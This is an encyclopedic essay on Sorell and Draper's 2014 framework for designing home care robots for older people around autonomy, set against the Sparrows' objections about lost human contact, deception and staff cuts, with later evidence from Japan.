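# Tom Sorell and Heather Draper's "Robot carers, ethics, and older people" (2014)

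## The home care robot and the Sparrows' case against it

A care robot is a machine meant to help, monitor or keep company with a person who needs care. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), the philosopher Tom Sorell and the bioethicist Heather Draper set out how engineers should design such robots for older people who are physically frail but mentally competent and live in their own homes. They named six values that a design should promote and put the user's autonomy first. In *In the hands of machines?* (2006), the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow had argued that robots cannot give older people care or companionship, and that bringing robots into aged care would most likely leave older people with less human company.

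Sorell and Draper wrote the paper for ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted an existing robot as a home companion for older people. A footnote discloses that both belonged to the project team. Draper was principal investigator on the University of Birmingham's ACCOMPANY grant, and Sorell was co-investigator. Their involvement could have biased them in the robot's favour, although they were fairly unenthusiastic about it.

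### The robot and its intended users

ACCOMPANY ran from October 2011 to September 2014. The University of Hertfordshire coordinated the project, which had test sites in Britain, the Netherlands and France. It cost about €4.8 million, of which the EU contributed some €3.7 million, according to CORDIS's *Acceptable robotiCs COMPanions for AgeiNg Years*, the project's entry in the European Commission's research database. The researchers began by asking which difficulties most threaten an older person's independence at home. According to ACCOMPANY's *Project Final Report*, they found from a literature review and focus groups that these were trouble moving about, trouble looking after oneself, and isolation.

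The robot was the Care-O-bot 3, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart. A news report from its launch, *Care-O-bot 3* (2008), described a one-armed machine 1.45 metres high that glided to the kitchen table, picked up a bottle with its three fingers and served drinks from a tray. Fraunhofer rebuilt the tray for ACCOMPANY because people in wheelchairs could not use the tablet computer attached to it.

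As Sorell and Draper describe it, the adapted robot was supposed to fetch and carry household objects on command. It would learn the user's routine, so that it could bring a drink at nine to someone who usually woke then, and it would remind the user of a doctor's appointment or a shopping order. It would keep track of where the user was, detect a fall and summon help. The tablet would be a video link to family or carers. The robot would also tell its user apart from visitors and give the user's orders more authority than theirs. Roboticists in Siena added a schematic face on the tablet, the "empathic mask", which could signal something like worry about the user, or displeasure when the user was impatient. They hoped this would help isolated people keep up their social skills.

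In tests, the robot's tasks were more modest. Duclos and Amirabdollahian's *Economic evaluation* (2014), a report for the project on the robot's market prospects, records that it carried a parcel or a cup from the kitchen to the living room, reminded people to drink, and let them see through its cameras from another room. It did this in flats specially fitted with sensors and cameras, in addition to those on the robot. The project completed 101 user tests and conceded in its final report that the robot was still far from working by itself in an older person's daily life.

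Sorell and Draper have in mind users who are legally able to make their own decisions, including signing contracts and making wills, but who are much less mobile than they were in middle age. Most would live alone. The framework leaves out people with dementia, and Sorell and Draper doubt that the robot would suit the very oldest. The restriction is important to their argument because the intended users can decide for themselves whether they want a robot in the house.

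### Telecare, the cheaper alternative

Many of these people already had access to telecare, a simpler set of alarms, sensors and video links that help people to live at home and can alert others to trouble. The oldest and best-known device is an alarm that the wearer sets off after a fall. Other sensors automatically detect smoke, an overflowing bath, an unusually long stay in bed, or a front door open at an odd hour. Some systems pass the signal to a response centre, which decides whether to send help. A webcam and a screen let a relative or a care worker "look in" without travelling. The user gives up some privacy in return for a quicker response in an emergency.

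Telecare cannot carry a tray, but for most of the other tasks on the Care-O-bot's list, a telecare device does something similar at a much lower price. The domain-b trade report *Care-O-bot, the robot butler is coming* (2015) put the material costs of one Care-O-bot 3 at close to a quarter of a million euros, too much for series production. Duclos and Amirabdollahian concluded that a full care version would have to sell for under €30,000. They listed a commercial home monitoring service, with camera, sensors and a staffed centre, at €1,500 plus €50 a month.

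Sorell and Draper thought a robot could combine physical help and several telecare functions in one machine, along with what they call presence, the power to make the person beside it no longer feel alone. But they were not convinced that the Care-O-bot, given its price and "relatively meagre capabilities", was the right form for machine-assisted care. They thought some mixture of telecare and simpler robots was more likely, and that the presumption in favour of cheap technology must stay strong until the Care-O-bot costs much less.

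### The Sparrows' argument

Sparrow and Sparrow had a different worry, which a fall in price would make worse. They wrote from the perspective of aged care rather than engineering, and asked what an older person would gain or lose if a robot did each of the jobs that roboticists had proposed (servant, cleaner, monitor, companion).

The Sparrows' argument starts with money. They expect financial pressure to lead care homes to use robots to look after the same residents with fewer staff, whatever the designers intend. They find it hard to object to a home keeping all its staff and using robots to improve care. In Australian high-care facilities, however, operators have little room to raise more from subsidies, fees and bonds, so they have to contain spending, and staff generally account for 75 to 80% of operating costs. Publicly funded home-care programmes were under similar strain and had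 begun to set strict limits on the hours of help each person received.

The Sparrows call this a "strong suspicion", and it is mainly a prediction about managers. They doubt that robots will soon be cheap enough to compete with care workers, who earn very little and, as the Sparrows point out, pay for their own food, transport and health care out of their wages. But they suspect that if robots do become good and cheap enough to enter aged care, the robots will replace care workers.

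ACCOMPANY's own economic report gives some idea of how the pressure would work. To set a ceiling on the yearly subscription for a companion version of the robot, Duclos and Amirabdollahian used the cost of a French social worker visiting for one hour a day, which at €9.43 an hour comes to about €3,440 a year. Several carers in the French tests suggested that, with a reliable system in place, someone who could no longer walk alone might need two visits a day instead of four or five. They had in mind a robot that could help a person stand up and get to the toilet, which the Care-O-bot could not yet do, so their suggestion is evidence of how people in the sector think rather than of any actual cut in visits. Duclos and Amirabdollahian wanted such a system to enrich human presence, with nurses using the time saved to talk to their patients. The Sparrows, writing earlier, accept that many roboticists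 want to free carers for companionship, but think it naive to expect human contact to survive the change.

Fewer staff hours would matter more because older people often don't get company elsewhere. The people who lift, wash, dress and feed a frail person, or clean the room, may be the only people that person regularly meets. The Sparrows cite an Australian figure that older people living alone spend over 79% of their waking time in isolation. They also cite research linking social contact to quality of life and to the prevention and treatment of depression, and what they acknowledge is a smaller body of work linking a lack of contact to earlier death.

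The Sparrows argue that handing over even housework to robots carries a risk, because a cleaner's visit may do an older person more good than the clean floor does, and a robot vacuum cleaner provides only the clean floor. They imagine a facility where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, who need never speak to a human being except one another and the occasional visitor. They take it as obvious that this would be a dystopia, however well the robots worked.

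So far the objection depends on what managers do, and it would not apply to a home that kept all its staff. The Sparrows also object to the robot itself. They argue that caring for someone involves more than completing tasks. It includes taking a person's hand, wiping away a tear, or being moved to tears oneself, and these acts make sense only between creatures who have bodies, suffer and die. Sometimes the only fitting response to another person's suffering is to acknowledge that we share the same frailties. A robot cannot respond in this way because it does not share them, however well it imitates the gesture.

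The Sparrows raise a related objection to robot companionship. Friends, and even pets, make demands on us from their own needs, often at inconvenient times, and the Sparrows think this is a large part of what makes such relationships absorbing. Makers of robot pets try to copy the effect with machines that get "bored" or "sulk", but also advertise them as less trouble than an animal because the owner can always switch them off. The Sparrows doubt that one product can be both absorbing and convenient in these ways. They also note that writers on robots often put words like "friend" and "emotions" in inverted commas, and they think this is justified. (Sorell and Draper do the same when they describe the Care-O-bot's "worry" and "displeasure".) The Sparrows do not claim to have proved that no machine could ever feel. They say there would presumably be nothing wrong with having robots as friends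 if the robots came to have real affection, but they consider such affection highly unlikely.

The Sparrows expect that some people will nevertheless feel cared for by a robot and be happier for it. They agree that, other things being equal, it is better to be happy than sad, but they object that in most cases this happiness will rest on a false belief that the robot is kind or is pleased to see its owner. The belief need not be a considered one, since someone who would deny it if asked may still respond to the robot as though it were true.

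To explain why a pleasant false belief counts as a harm, the Sparrows borrow a thought experiment from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Inside it you would seem to be writing a great novel or making friends, and you would not know that none of it was happening. Most people, on reflection, would not give up their real lives for the machine. If we cared only about how life feels from the inside, we would have no reason to refuse. So we must want some things to be true and not merely to seem true, and being loved is surely one of them.

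The Sparrows see a person who feels loved by a robot as being in a small version of Nozick's machine. She wanted someone to care about her, and nobody does, even though she feels that someone does. She may also be worse off than before, since people with false beliefs about their situation are less able to get what they want. If she believes she already has a devoted companion, she has less reason to look for one. The Sparrows also criticize whoever provided the robot, because deliberately deceiving people, even to make them happy, treats them as objects to be managed instead of respecting them as persons. This criticism does not apply when people enjoy a robot while knowing exactly what it is, but the Sparrows think their pleasure would be slight, comparable to having an interesting view from the window.

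The Sparrows' remaining point concerns control over one's own life, and it bears most directly on a framework that puts autonomy first. They think care robots are likely to make older people less independent, though promoters often say the opposite. A resident who tells the cleaner where the armchair should go is making a small decision in a place where other people make most of them. When the cleaner moves the chair, the resident gets the room as she wants it and sees that another person thinks her wishes count. The Sparrows hold that this recognition lets her experience the decision as an exercise of autonomy, because self-respect depends on the respect of others. A robot could satisfy her desire by putting the armchair in the same place, but no one would have given her wish any moral weight. Robert Sparrow returned to this idea of recognition in a 2015 paper.

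The Sparrows accept some uses of robots in aged care. They allow that a robot might help human carers lift and turn bedridden people, or carry meal and medication trays, provided that nobody cuts staff numbers or hours, though they suspect that few providers would meet this condition. They also see some merit in robot monitoring where repeated visits from people would be intrusive, but they fear that families and carers might rely on the monitor and let their relationship with the older person lapse. For anything beyond this, they want the informed agreement of older people, which they propose to seek through a special kind of poll.

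## The six values and the priority of autonomy

The Sparrows want older people's informed agreement before robots do much in aged care. Sorell and Draper want that too, but they also give the older person authority over what the robot does once it is in the house. They reason that an older person with capacity, meaning the legal ability to make her own decisions, is as much an adult as anyone younger.

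### The argument from equal adulthood

Sorell and Draper think that, until cognitive impairment sets in, older people keep every adult's right to make mistakes and take the consequences. A middle-aged man's choice of lover is not normally his family's business, even if he depends on his daughter for meals and laundry and she dislikes his new girlfriend. Her dislike could settle the matter when he is eighty only if something about being old made him less able to lead his own life. Sorell and Draper do not think that stiff legs or a worsening memory are enough, because plenty of younger people are forgetful or have lost mobility in an accident, and nobody takes their decisions away from them. Cognitive impairment could be enough, but many people grow old without it.

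Sorell and Draper argue that frailty and isolation are weaker reasons to treat an older person differently when technology can make up for them. Without such technology, she may be unable to act on her decisions or to get help when they go wrong. A robot that helps her do both therefore weakens the case for other people to take over.

This approach takes able-bodied adult life as its standard, which is open to question. In *Robots and human dignity* (2014), Amanda Sharkey instead proposed using the capability approach to judge a care robot by whether it widens or narrows the range of essential things a frail person can do. Sorell and Draper reject that approach in a footnote. They trace Martha Nussbaum's philosophical version of it to Aristotle's idea of a species' flourishing, which they object favours some stages of life over others. The same objection could apply to extending the norms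 of healthy adults to the frail. Sorell and Draper could reply that they take only the right to decide from middle age, not a view of what makes a life good. Sharkey herself thinks the capability approach needs more work before it fits later life.

If the argument from equal adulthood is right, the robot should by default be designed around the user's wishes rather than carers' convenience. Sorell and Draper accept that this can make carers' lives harder. For example, an older woman might use her video link to talk in private with a younger man who her family suspects is after her money. The technology adds to the family's worries, but she is still free to use it.

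Sorell and Draper would even let the user, rather than a telecare response centre, decide what counts as an emergency. They prefer a house that alerts the householder herself, provided she is competent. If a sensor alerts her that she has missed her tablets, she can decide whether to take them. If she falls and thinks she can cope, nobody has to come.

### Six values, and the sailor

Sorell and Draper list six values that a care robot's design must promote:

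- autonomy: being able to set one's own goals in life and choose the means to them
- independence: being able to carry out one's goals without other people's permission, help or resources
- enablement: having, or being able to get, the means to realise one's goals and choices
- safety: being able to avoid pain or harm readily
- privacy: being able to pursue one's goals and act on one's choices unobserved
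- social connectedness: regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet

Autonomy and independence are easy to confuse, and Sorell and Draper separate them with the example of a sailor. A man chooses a life at sea but can live it only if a shipping company hires him. His choice is autonomous, but he would be an independent sailor only if he had a suitable boat of his own for as long as he wanted to sail. Similarly, many older people make their own decisions but depend on others to carry them out. A robot can reduce the dependence that comes from physical weakness, but not the dependence that comes from a lack of money. People who work in care often use "independence" more narrowly, to mean staying clean, fed, sheltered and unharmed without constant help. Sorell and Draper think robots readily promote this narrower kind of independence.

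### How the values conflict

Sorell and Draper would have the robot let an older woman get up without her walking frame if she would rather be bruised for a week than use the frame or stay in her chair. They would also let her switch off the robot's reminders about the frame, and perhaps switch them on again later. Younger adults take similar risks without asking anyone. Sorell and Draper concede that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they want the threshold for interfering to be quite high, because a sufficiently cautious safety regime could undermine the woman's autonomy entirely.

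The opposite case comes from the robot ethicists Amanda and Noel Sharkey. A user orders a lifting robot to drop him off a high balcony. Sorell and Draper think the robot should refuse, even if the man is competent and has thought it through, because a robot could not normally tell whether this was so. They think it should also stop a task if the user falls or his vital signs suddenly change. They argue that a human helper who respected autonomy would do the same, because death and medical emergencies end or disrupt a person's ability to choose.

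The argument from the robot's ignorance would no longer apply if a robot could reliably judge competence. The argument from the loss of future choices would still apply, but it could justify much more interference than Sorell and Draper want, because getting up without the frame makes a broken hip more likely, and a broken hip also disrupts the exercise of autonomy. They rely on the size of the harm to distinguish the two cases, and they give no rule for the cases in between.

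Sorell and Draper value privacy partly because it lets a person find out, unobserved, what she can still do and plan around it. They also cite surveys in which telecare users disliked losing control over who learns that they are getting frailer. A robot should therefore not normally be able to report on its user, or let anyone into the house, without permission. If a flood sensor goes off, the robot may cut off the water at once, as long as it then asks the user what she wants done next. Asking an outsider instead would undermine her autonomy, unless she was incapacitated.

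Falls are harder to deal with. Sorell and Draper say that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes, and also that a fall need not be an emergency if the person feels able to cope. The two statements are consistent if the robot reports only the falls that leave someone badly hurt or unable to answer. But they do not say so, and an engineer would have to know. (ACCOMPANY later put the question of falls to focus groups.)

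Sorell and Draper find social connectedness less problematic. Company is usually good for physical and mental health, but more contact can also give busybodies more power. They therefore value contact that users choose, with people they choose. A user who disliked everyone available could understandably prefer to be alone, though Sorell and Draper think the internet gives access to so many people that she is unlikely to have reason to avoid them all.

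Enablement causes the most difficulty. Physiotherapists persuade, and sometimes coerce, patients into repeating uncomfortable movements after a stroke or an amputation. Sorell and Draper argue that whether a robot may do the same depends on what the user agreed to when it came into her home. The state can take back an exercise device it funded if the device goes unused, but taking back a care robot would also remove everything else it does for her. They add that a preference for solitude is a matter of taste, whereas working against a robot programmed to maintain one's independence is "a kind of resistance to independence". A robot that refused to do what its user could reasonably do for herself would not necessarily be working against her autonomy.

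This is the least convincing part of the framework. Sorell and Draper define autonomy to include choosing the means to one's goals. A woman who can make her own tea may want the robot to bring it so that she has the energy to go out in the afternoon. She has chosen a means, and calling this resistance to independence assumes that she ought to care more about independence than about going out. Her earlier agreement better justifies the robot's refusal. But then it matters whether she can change her mind, and Sorell and Draper do not say whether she can, as they do for the reminders to use the frame.

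Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, takes a stricter view. The paper discusses ROB-IN, a Spanish project to build a robot for older people who are competent and receive public home help. If a user who should avoid salt salts her food anyway, a relative might be justified in trying to remove the salt, but Liedo thinks the robot would not be. Following the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, Liedo argues that permissible paternalism (interfering with people for their own good) requires a certain kind of relationship between persons, which a robot cannot have. The robot may at most play a part in an intervention that people have decided on and must justify. On this view, any coercion in Sorell and Draper's example would have to come from the physiotherapist.

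### Companion, helper and enabler

The conflicts are hard to settle partly because the robot plays several roles, and people expect different behaviour in each. Sorell and Draper compare the Care-O-bot, in its role as a companion, to the paid companions of late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century England. They lived with an employer, usually a single person, kept them company and helped with light duties such as sewing. The employer's wishes mattered most, though people thought it unseemly to be very rude to a companion.

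A helper may be a servant, a professional or a volunteer. Servants do as they are told and keep household matters private, which suits the idea that the user controls the robot. Nurses have their own views about how much help to give and when, so patients sometimes have to accommodate them. A friend who volunteers is closer to an equal, and people don't order their friends about. An enabler has knowledge and skills that the other person lacks. This suggests a kind of superiority and raises the question of who should give way when the two disagree.

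A user who asks for tea might expect a servant to fetch it, a nurse to ask whether she has been on her feet today, and a rehabilitation coach to tell her to get it herself. A designer has to decide which of them the robot should resemble at that moment. Sorell and Draper argue that autonomy should prevail when it conflicts with the norms of a role.

### What "priority" means

Sorell and Draper call autonomy the "organizing value" of the framework and say that it should normally be the ruling value in design. The balcony case shows that they do not think autonomy always outweighs safety. But they warn against concluding from that case that safety comes first, since most threats to safety do not end in major injury. Their position amounts to a strong presumption in favor of the user's choice, which stands unless it threatens her life or risks serious harm. Anyone who wants to override it has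 to justify doing so.

Autonomy also limits which values designers may add to the list. Any added value must be consistent with autonomy or have "some independent moral grounding". The second condition rules out little, because most values that anyone would seriously propose, such as fairness to carers, have some moral grounding of their own.

Giving autonomy this much weight also makes general rules for robots harder to apply. In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017), Sorell and Draper examined five principles from a retreat on robot ethics sponsored by British research councils. They found difficulties in interpreting three of them, partly because the designers of a care robot may be trying to help its users live by their own choices.

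The "empathic mask", a tablet face that shows displeasure when the user is impatient, is a good test of how firm the presumption in favour of autonomy is. Its designers deliberately made the robot less than fully obedient. Sorell and Draper think the mask might have a broadly therapeutic benefit even if the older person does not much like it.

They reach this view through the finding that older people on ACCOMPANY's panels apparently did not see "co-learning", the process by which robot and user adapt to each other, as a major concern. Sorell and Draper do not infer that the project should drop co-learning. They think a design may include features that users do not want, or do not want much, if the designers have consulted groups of older people and listened to them on balance, and if the robot adapts to the individual user instead of "coming up with an agenda of its own".

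This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Nobody's life or health is in danger when an old man is short with a machine, so the presumption in favour of his wishes ought to hold. We do not put devices in younger adults' homes to improve their manners. Consulting a panel is also different from getting this man's consent, and elsewhere Sorell and Draper criticise engineers who may think they know better than their users. The mask's frown does interfere with him much less than a refusal would, though. The simplest fix would be to let him turn the mask off, as the woman with the walking frame can turn off her reminders. In *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People*, Draper and Sorell (2014) put a similar case to potential users, some of whom rejected the idea outright.

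### Dementia, dependence and the carers

Leaving out people with dementia makes the priority of autonomy much easier to defend, because the argument from equal adulthood depends on capacity. But Sorell and Draper describe the robot as a semi-permanent fixture in one person's home, and that person may lose capacity while the robot is there. They don't say what should happen then. Liedo, whose framework has the same restriction, says that someone who loses capacity is no longer a suitable user. This rule would take the robot away just as the person came to need more help.

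People also don't usually lose all their capacity at once. Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, objects to treating autonomy as all or nothing, because a person who cannot make every decision may still be able to make some. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, extends the discussion to early dementia, using the idea of relational autonomy, in which other people help to constitute and sustain a person's ability to lead her own life. Relatives who know her values can speak for her when she no longer can. Kropf cites Sorell and Draper with approval but disagrees with them about risk. Kropf thinks a person or a robot may step in if someone is about to fall out of a chair, and that doing so even strengthens relational autonomy. This may be right for a person with dementia. But if it were applied to the woman who prefers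 her bruises, she would lose her main argument, because protecting her against her will would count as respecting her autonomy.

Sorell and Draper themselves raise the objection that their framework considers carers only through safety and social connectedness. It accounts for the threat carers can pose to an older person's autonomy, but not for carers' hard work and sometimes their sacrifices. So perhaps her autonomy should count for less the more her care restricts other people's choices. She might then have less freedom to take risks that could leave her more dependent, and the robot might monitor her more closely and report more to her carers.

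Sorell and Draper reply that autonomous older people do not necessarily overburden their carers, even when they are dependent. They add that their subject is the design of robots, not fairness to carers in general. Because the users they consider are only moderately disabled, they say, the trade-off between autonomy and high dependence does not arise. They grant that what carers may know and which decisions they may veto are difficult questions, but they generally put the burden of proof on the carers.

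The reply works for the users Sorell and Draper have in mind, at least at first. It would not work for someone who needs help several times a day, and a bad fall can suddenly leave a moderately disabled person needing that much help. If the person's daughter then has to give up work, she bears the consequences of a risk she had no say in. A workshop report on care, autonomy and technology from the University of Oxford (2024) treats care as a negotiation, for example between the labour rights of carers and the needs of the people they look after. Sorell and Draper leave room for negotiation, but the carer starts it at a disadvantage. Liedo also leaves the effects on carers to later research.

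Li complains more broadly that care-robot design relies on an individualistic idea of autonomy, as self-determination and self-sufficiency. Li's main example is KOMPAÏ, a European robot that helps people to walk and reports their health data to staff. Li mentions Sorell and Draper only in passing, for their definition of autonomy, but the complaint could apply to them too. People often decide with others, and may put their family's wishes before their own. Li cites research on patients who chose to die in a hospital partly to spare their relatives. This does not seem to count against Sorell and Draper's definition, since these patients set a goal and chose the means to it. Li's point about relationships is more damaging. Someone who practises walking with KOMPAÏ no longer has a carer to talk to while she does it, and she may not have realised that she was giving this up.

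Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, doubt that autonomy helps much in deciding which tasks robots should take over. They prefer to ask how a task affects a person's sense of dignity in front of others. Adults normally wash and use the toilet alone, so many might prefer a machine's help with these to a person's, while human carers should mostly handle cooking and help with eating. Sorell and Draper would presumably let the user choose, and the user might well do so on these grounds.

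A study at a hospital in Barcelona gives some evidence for a relational view. Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) observed a robot arm feeding snacks to nine patients who could barely move their upper bodies but had no cognitive impairment. Each patient used it for five meals. They had very little control. Some could have only skimmed yogurt, because other desserts fell off the spoon, and an engineer needed about 20 minutes to set up the arm before each snack. The patients still said the robot was good for their autonomy. The researchers conclude that what matters to people this dependent is confidence in the network of people and devices that looks after them. The attention may also have pleased them, since staff crowded in to watch and a hospital director came to greet a man who usually spent the day alone. One patient said he would tell others that it was better to eat on their own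 if they could.

Another of the nine, a man of 74, told the researchers that when someone fed him, he wanted that person to be comfortable. Sorell and Draper's framework can take account of a carer's comfort when the user cares about it, as he did, but otherwise the carer has to argue for it herself.

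## Where the two sides disagree: human contact, deception and choice

Sorell and Draper address the Sparrows' objections, though they did not write their paper as a reply to them. They do so mainly through a list of seven concerns about care robots that the philosopher Shannon Vallor drew from the literature in 2011. Vallor traced four of the seven at least partly to the Sparrows, including human contact but not autonomy. Sorell and Draper discuss autonomy first and then human contact.

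| Vallor's concern | Traced to the Sparrows? | Sorell and Draper's response |
|---|---|---|
| Treating older people as "problems" for technology to solve | Yes | No direct discussion |
| Effects on capabilities, freedom, autonomy and dignity | No | The main subject of the paper |
| Effects on engagement with one's surroundings | No | Brief, in defence of the robot's social features |
| Effects on privacy | No | One of the six values |
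| Quality of the physical and psychological care a robot can give | Yes | Brief, in defence of the robot's social features |
| Effects on contact with family and carers | Yes | Presence and video links |
| Deception and infantilisation | Yes | No direct discussion |

The Sparrows had discussed the quality of care to argue that robots cannot care for anyone. Sorell and Draper discuss it to defend the "empathic mask", without claiming that the robot cares. They think presence is necessary for a robot companion but "far from sufficient" for a carer, so the disagreement is largely about whether something less than care is worth having.

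Sorell and Draper also offer no sustained argument about the pressure on providers to cut staff. Their robot is meant for one person's home, where no manager decides whether to cut a night shift. But many people at home depend on paid visits, and Sorell and Draper cite research in which assistive technology reduced visits from carers. They say only that it is not always easy to tell whether telecare has to increase isolation.

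### Presence and visits by video

Sorell and Draper's first answer to isolation is presence, a quality that a familiar cuddly toy has but a mop or a newspaper lacks. A child in a room with only a bed will probably feel alone, however comfortable the bed is. The child probably won't feel alone with the toy there, even if years of handling have turned it into a lump of cloth.

The Care-O-bot has what they call "sophisticated presence". It moves around with the user, appears to take an interest in what she is doing, suggests activities and reacts to her commands. They contrast it with a television set used for video calls. A daughter's face on the screen may relieve her mother's loneliness during the call, but the robot is still there when the call is over. They admit that its "conversation" deserved the inverted commas. (They were writing before large language models made fluent talk with machines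 common.)

Their evidence comes from older people who spent short periods with the robot in an experimental smart home. Some could imagine becoming attached to it, but short trials cannot show whether the effect lasts. Sharkey and Sharkey's *Granny and the robots* (2012) repeats a Reuters report that residents of a Japanese care home liked a talking robot for about a month and then lost interest. The home's director said that stuffed animals were more popular, roughly as the example of the cuddly toy would suggest.

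However, appealing to presence does not answer the Sparrows' objection, because presence is defined by how the person feels. The Sparrows already accept that some people will feel better with a robot, but they object that such people may still have nobody.

The video link is a better answer because it connects the user with real people. Sorell and Draper point out that someone hard of hearing may follow a conversation better through earphones than in a noisy room. They suggest that a simple robot for constant presence, combined with regular video calls, might work best against loneliness. They add that visits in person might be better still, but "could be expensive in time and money". The Sparrows fear that families and providers will reason this way.

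The Sharkeys also fear that a son who can steer a robot around his mother's flat may be less likely to visit her, and that the robot may ease his guilt about staying away. They imagine the family saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to".

Studies of telepresence robots, which carry a screen and camera that a distant visitor can use, give some support to the hopeful view. *Care partner experience with telepresence robots in long-term care during COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the robots let more relatives take part, and at more flexible times. Staff in a Canadian study described in *Living with a robot at home* thought that regular virtual visits made some residents with dementia less lonely and agitated. But in *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness*, a study of video calls in care homes, some residents became agitated after a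 call, which discouraged some staff from using the robot. This evidence comes mostly from the impressions of staff and relatives. The pandemic studies also cannot show whether video calls displace ordinary visits, because families often could not visit in person.

### Do robots replace staff?

Robert Sparrow restated the prediction about staffing in *Robots in aged care* (2015). Sparrow argues that a person could also meet any real need that a robot meets, so replacement is always possible. Sparrow expects charities and governments to replace staff too, because they have to compete with private companies that cut costs where they can.

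Sparrow also responds to the usual case for care robots, which is that rich countries will have too few workers to look after their older people. He argues that robots can solve this shortage only by doing work that people would otherwise have done. This is a good argument against anyone who promises that robots will both solve the shortage and replace nobody. But it does not show that older people will have less human contact, since in a severe shortage a robot may be doing a job that would otherwise go unfilled.

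In *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care*, Prescott objects that the Sparrows describe a slippery slope without showing how likely we are to slide down it, and adds that we should consider what could stop the slide. The best evidence on this comes from Japan, where the government subsidises robots in nursing homes.

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, analysed a 2017 survey of 857 non-profit nursing homes. About 26% used some kind of robot. Homes that struggle to hire may be more likely to buy robots, so simply comparing homes with and without them could mislead. The researchers therefore used differences between prefectures in how many robots the local government planned to subsidise. If those plans were linked to staffing only through robots, they work rather like a natural experiment.

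By this method, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. Managers were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All the growth was in "non-regular" staff, who have flexible contracts and fewer benefits and often work part-time. The estimates for regular staff were negative but not statistically significant.

These results are evidence against the prediction that robots will lead to fewer carers, but weaker evidence than the percentages make them seem. The survey did not record hours worked, so the researchers could not calculate how much staff time each resident received. Two part-time workers may spend no more time with a resident than one full-time worker, and the resident may know them less well. The effect also seems very large given that the devices were most often monitors that alert staff when someone leaves bed or falls. Without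 the adjustment for subsidies, homes with robots had only 3 to 8% more staff.

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston give smaller estimates in a second project, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), which followed Japanese homes over time and recorded which tasks the robots did. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they report that doubling a home's monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more caregiving staff, or roughly 1.2 extra people. They also found that staff left less often and shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, as roboticists had hoped and the Sparrows had thought it naive to expect. But Lee told Engineers Ireland that demand rose for part-time, less experienced workers and fell for more experienced ones.

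Care seems to have improved in some respects. Homes that added robots used restraints less and had fewer cases of bedsores. However, robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls, so the freedom Sorell and Draper want to protect carries a physical risk. More staff may explain part of the improvement in bedsores. In *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, which draws on surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese homes between 2020 and 2024, homes with more staff per resident reported fewer bedsores, though staffing was not associated with the use of restraints. A provider that bought robots and cut staff might therefore not get the same results.

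Conditions in Japan also favour using robots to supplement staff rather than replace them. The care sector there has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the national average, and the law required the nursing homes in the 2017 survey to be non-profit. The Sparrows were thinking of Australian homes, many of them run for profit, that could save money by employing fewer people. The Japanese evidence shows that robots need not reduce staff, but it is much less informative about what a for-profit chain would do with a machine that could wash and feed people.

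Residents can lose human contact even if staff numbers stay the same. Care professionals interviewed for *The expected benefits of using social robots* hoped that a robot could remind residents to take their medication and answer questions they ask repeatedly. One said this would "save us another walk", but a lonely resident may have counted that walk as a visit.

Farmer replies in *Emotional connection*, an essay for the Fabian Society, that this worry is a criticism of a care system in which many older people see nobody except the staff who meet their physical needs. If they had friends and family around them, a robot could help them eat and bathe without leaving them lonely. Farmer seems right to blame the system, but robots will be introduced into the system as it is now, where a resident could still lose her only conversation of the morning.

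### Simpler machines, and institutions before homes

The two sides largely agree about the humanoid robot itself. Sorell and Draper ask what recommends it over cheaper devices and say that, once cost is counted, the answer "may be 'Nothing'". Sparrow cites them in support of this view and adds handrails, ramps and better-designed rooms to the cheaper alternatives.

Sparrow predicted that care robots would succeed in institutions before they did in private homes. Homes are cluttered and differ from one another, whereas an institution can adapt its building to the robot and give it a fixed job such as delivering meals. It can also spread the cost of buying and supporting the robot over many residents. Sparrow thought a robot in every home highly unlikely for at least several decades. Success at home would not remove the objection either, since an older person living alone with robots might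 have as little company as one in an automated nursing home.

The Japanese survey fits the first part of this forecast. The share of nursing homes with robots rose from 17.6% in 2016 to 26% in 2017, and larger homes were more likely to have them. The survey covered only institutions, so it can't be used to compare them with private homes. Subsidies also encouraged these institutions to adopt robots. According to Eggleston and colleagues, few other countries have widely adopted robots, even in long-term care.

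The survey supports the preference for simple machines more clearly. Monitoring robots were in 14.9% of the homes, and communication robots, which are meant to comfort and interact with residents, were in only 2.8%. Prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), which would have been little help in buying a Care-O-bot. Many of the devices that Japan counts as robots do much the same job as the telecare sensors that Sorell and Draper preferred.

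### Does presence depend on deception?

The Sparrows object that people who feel cared for by a robot are usually happy because they believe something false. This objection applies to presence only if someone has to hold a false belief to stop feeling alone. The example of the child with the cuddly toy suggests that they don't, since many children know a toy is not alive and are comforted by it anyway.

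In *Granny and the robots*, the Sharkeys make a similar reply, although they share many of the Sparrows' other worries. They think the charge of deception "oversimplifies the issue". An older person may suspend disbelief, as people do at the theatre, and enjoy treating a robot as though it understood her while knowing that it doesn't. The Sharkeys cite research by the sociologist Sherry Turkle and colleagues in which children still saw two robots as possible friends even after researchers showed them how the machines worked.

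They also describe benefits that come from more contact with other people. When researchers gave care home residents Paro, a robot seal covered in fur, the residents talked to one another more. An 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he got a robot dog, because it gave them something to talk about, which didn't require anyone to believe the dog was real.

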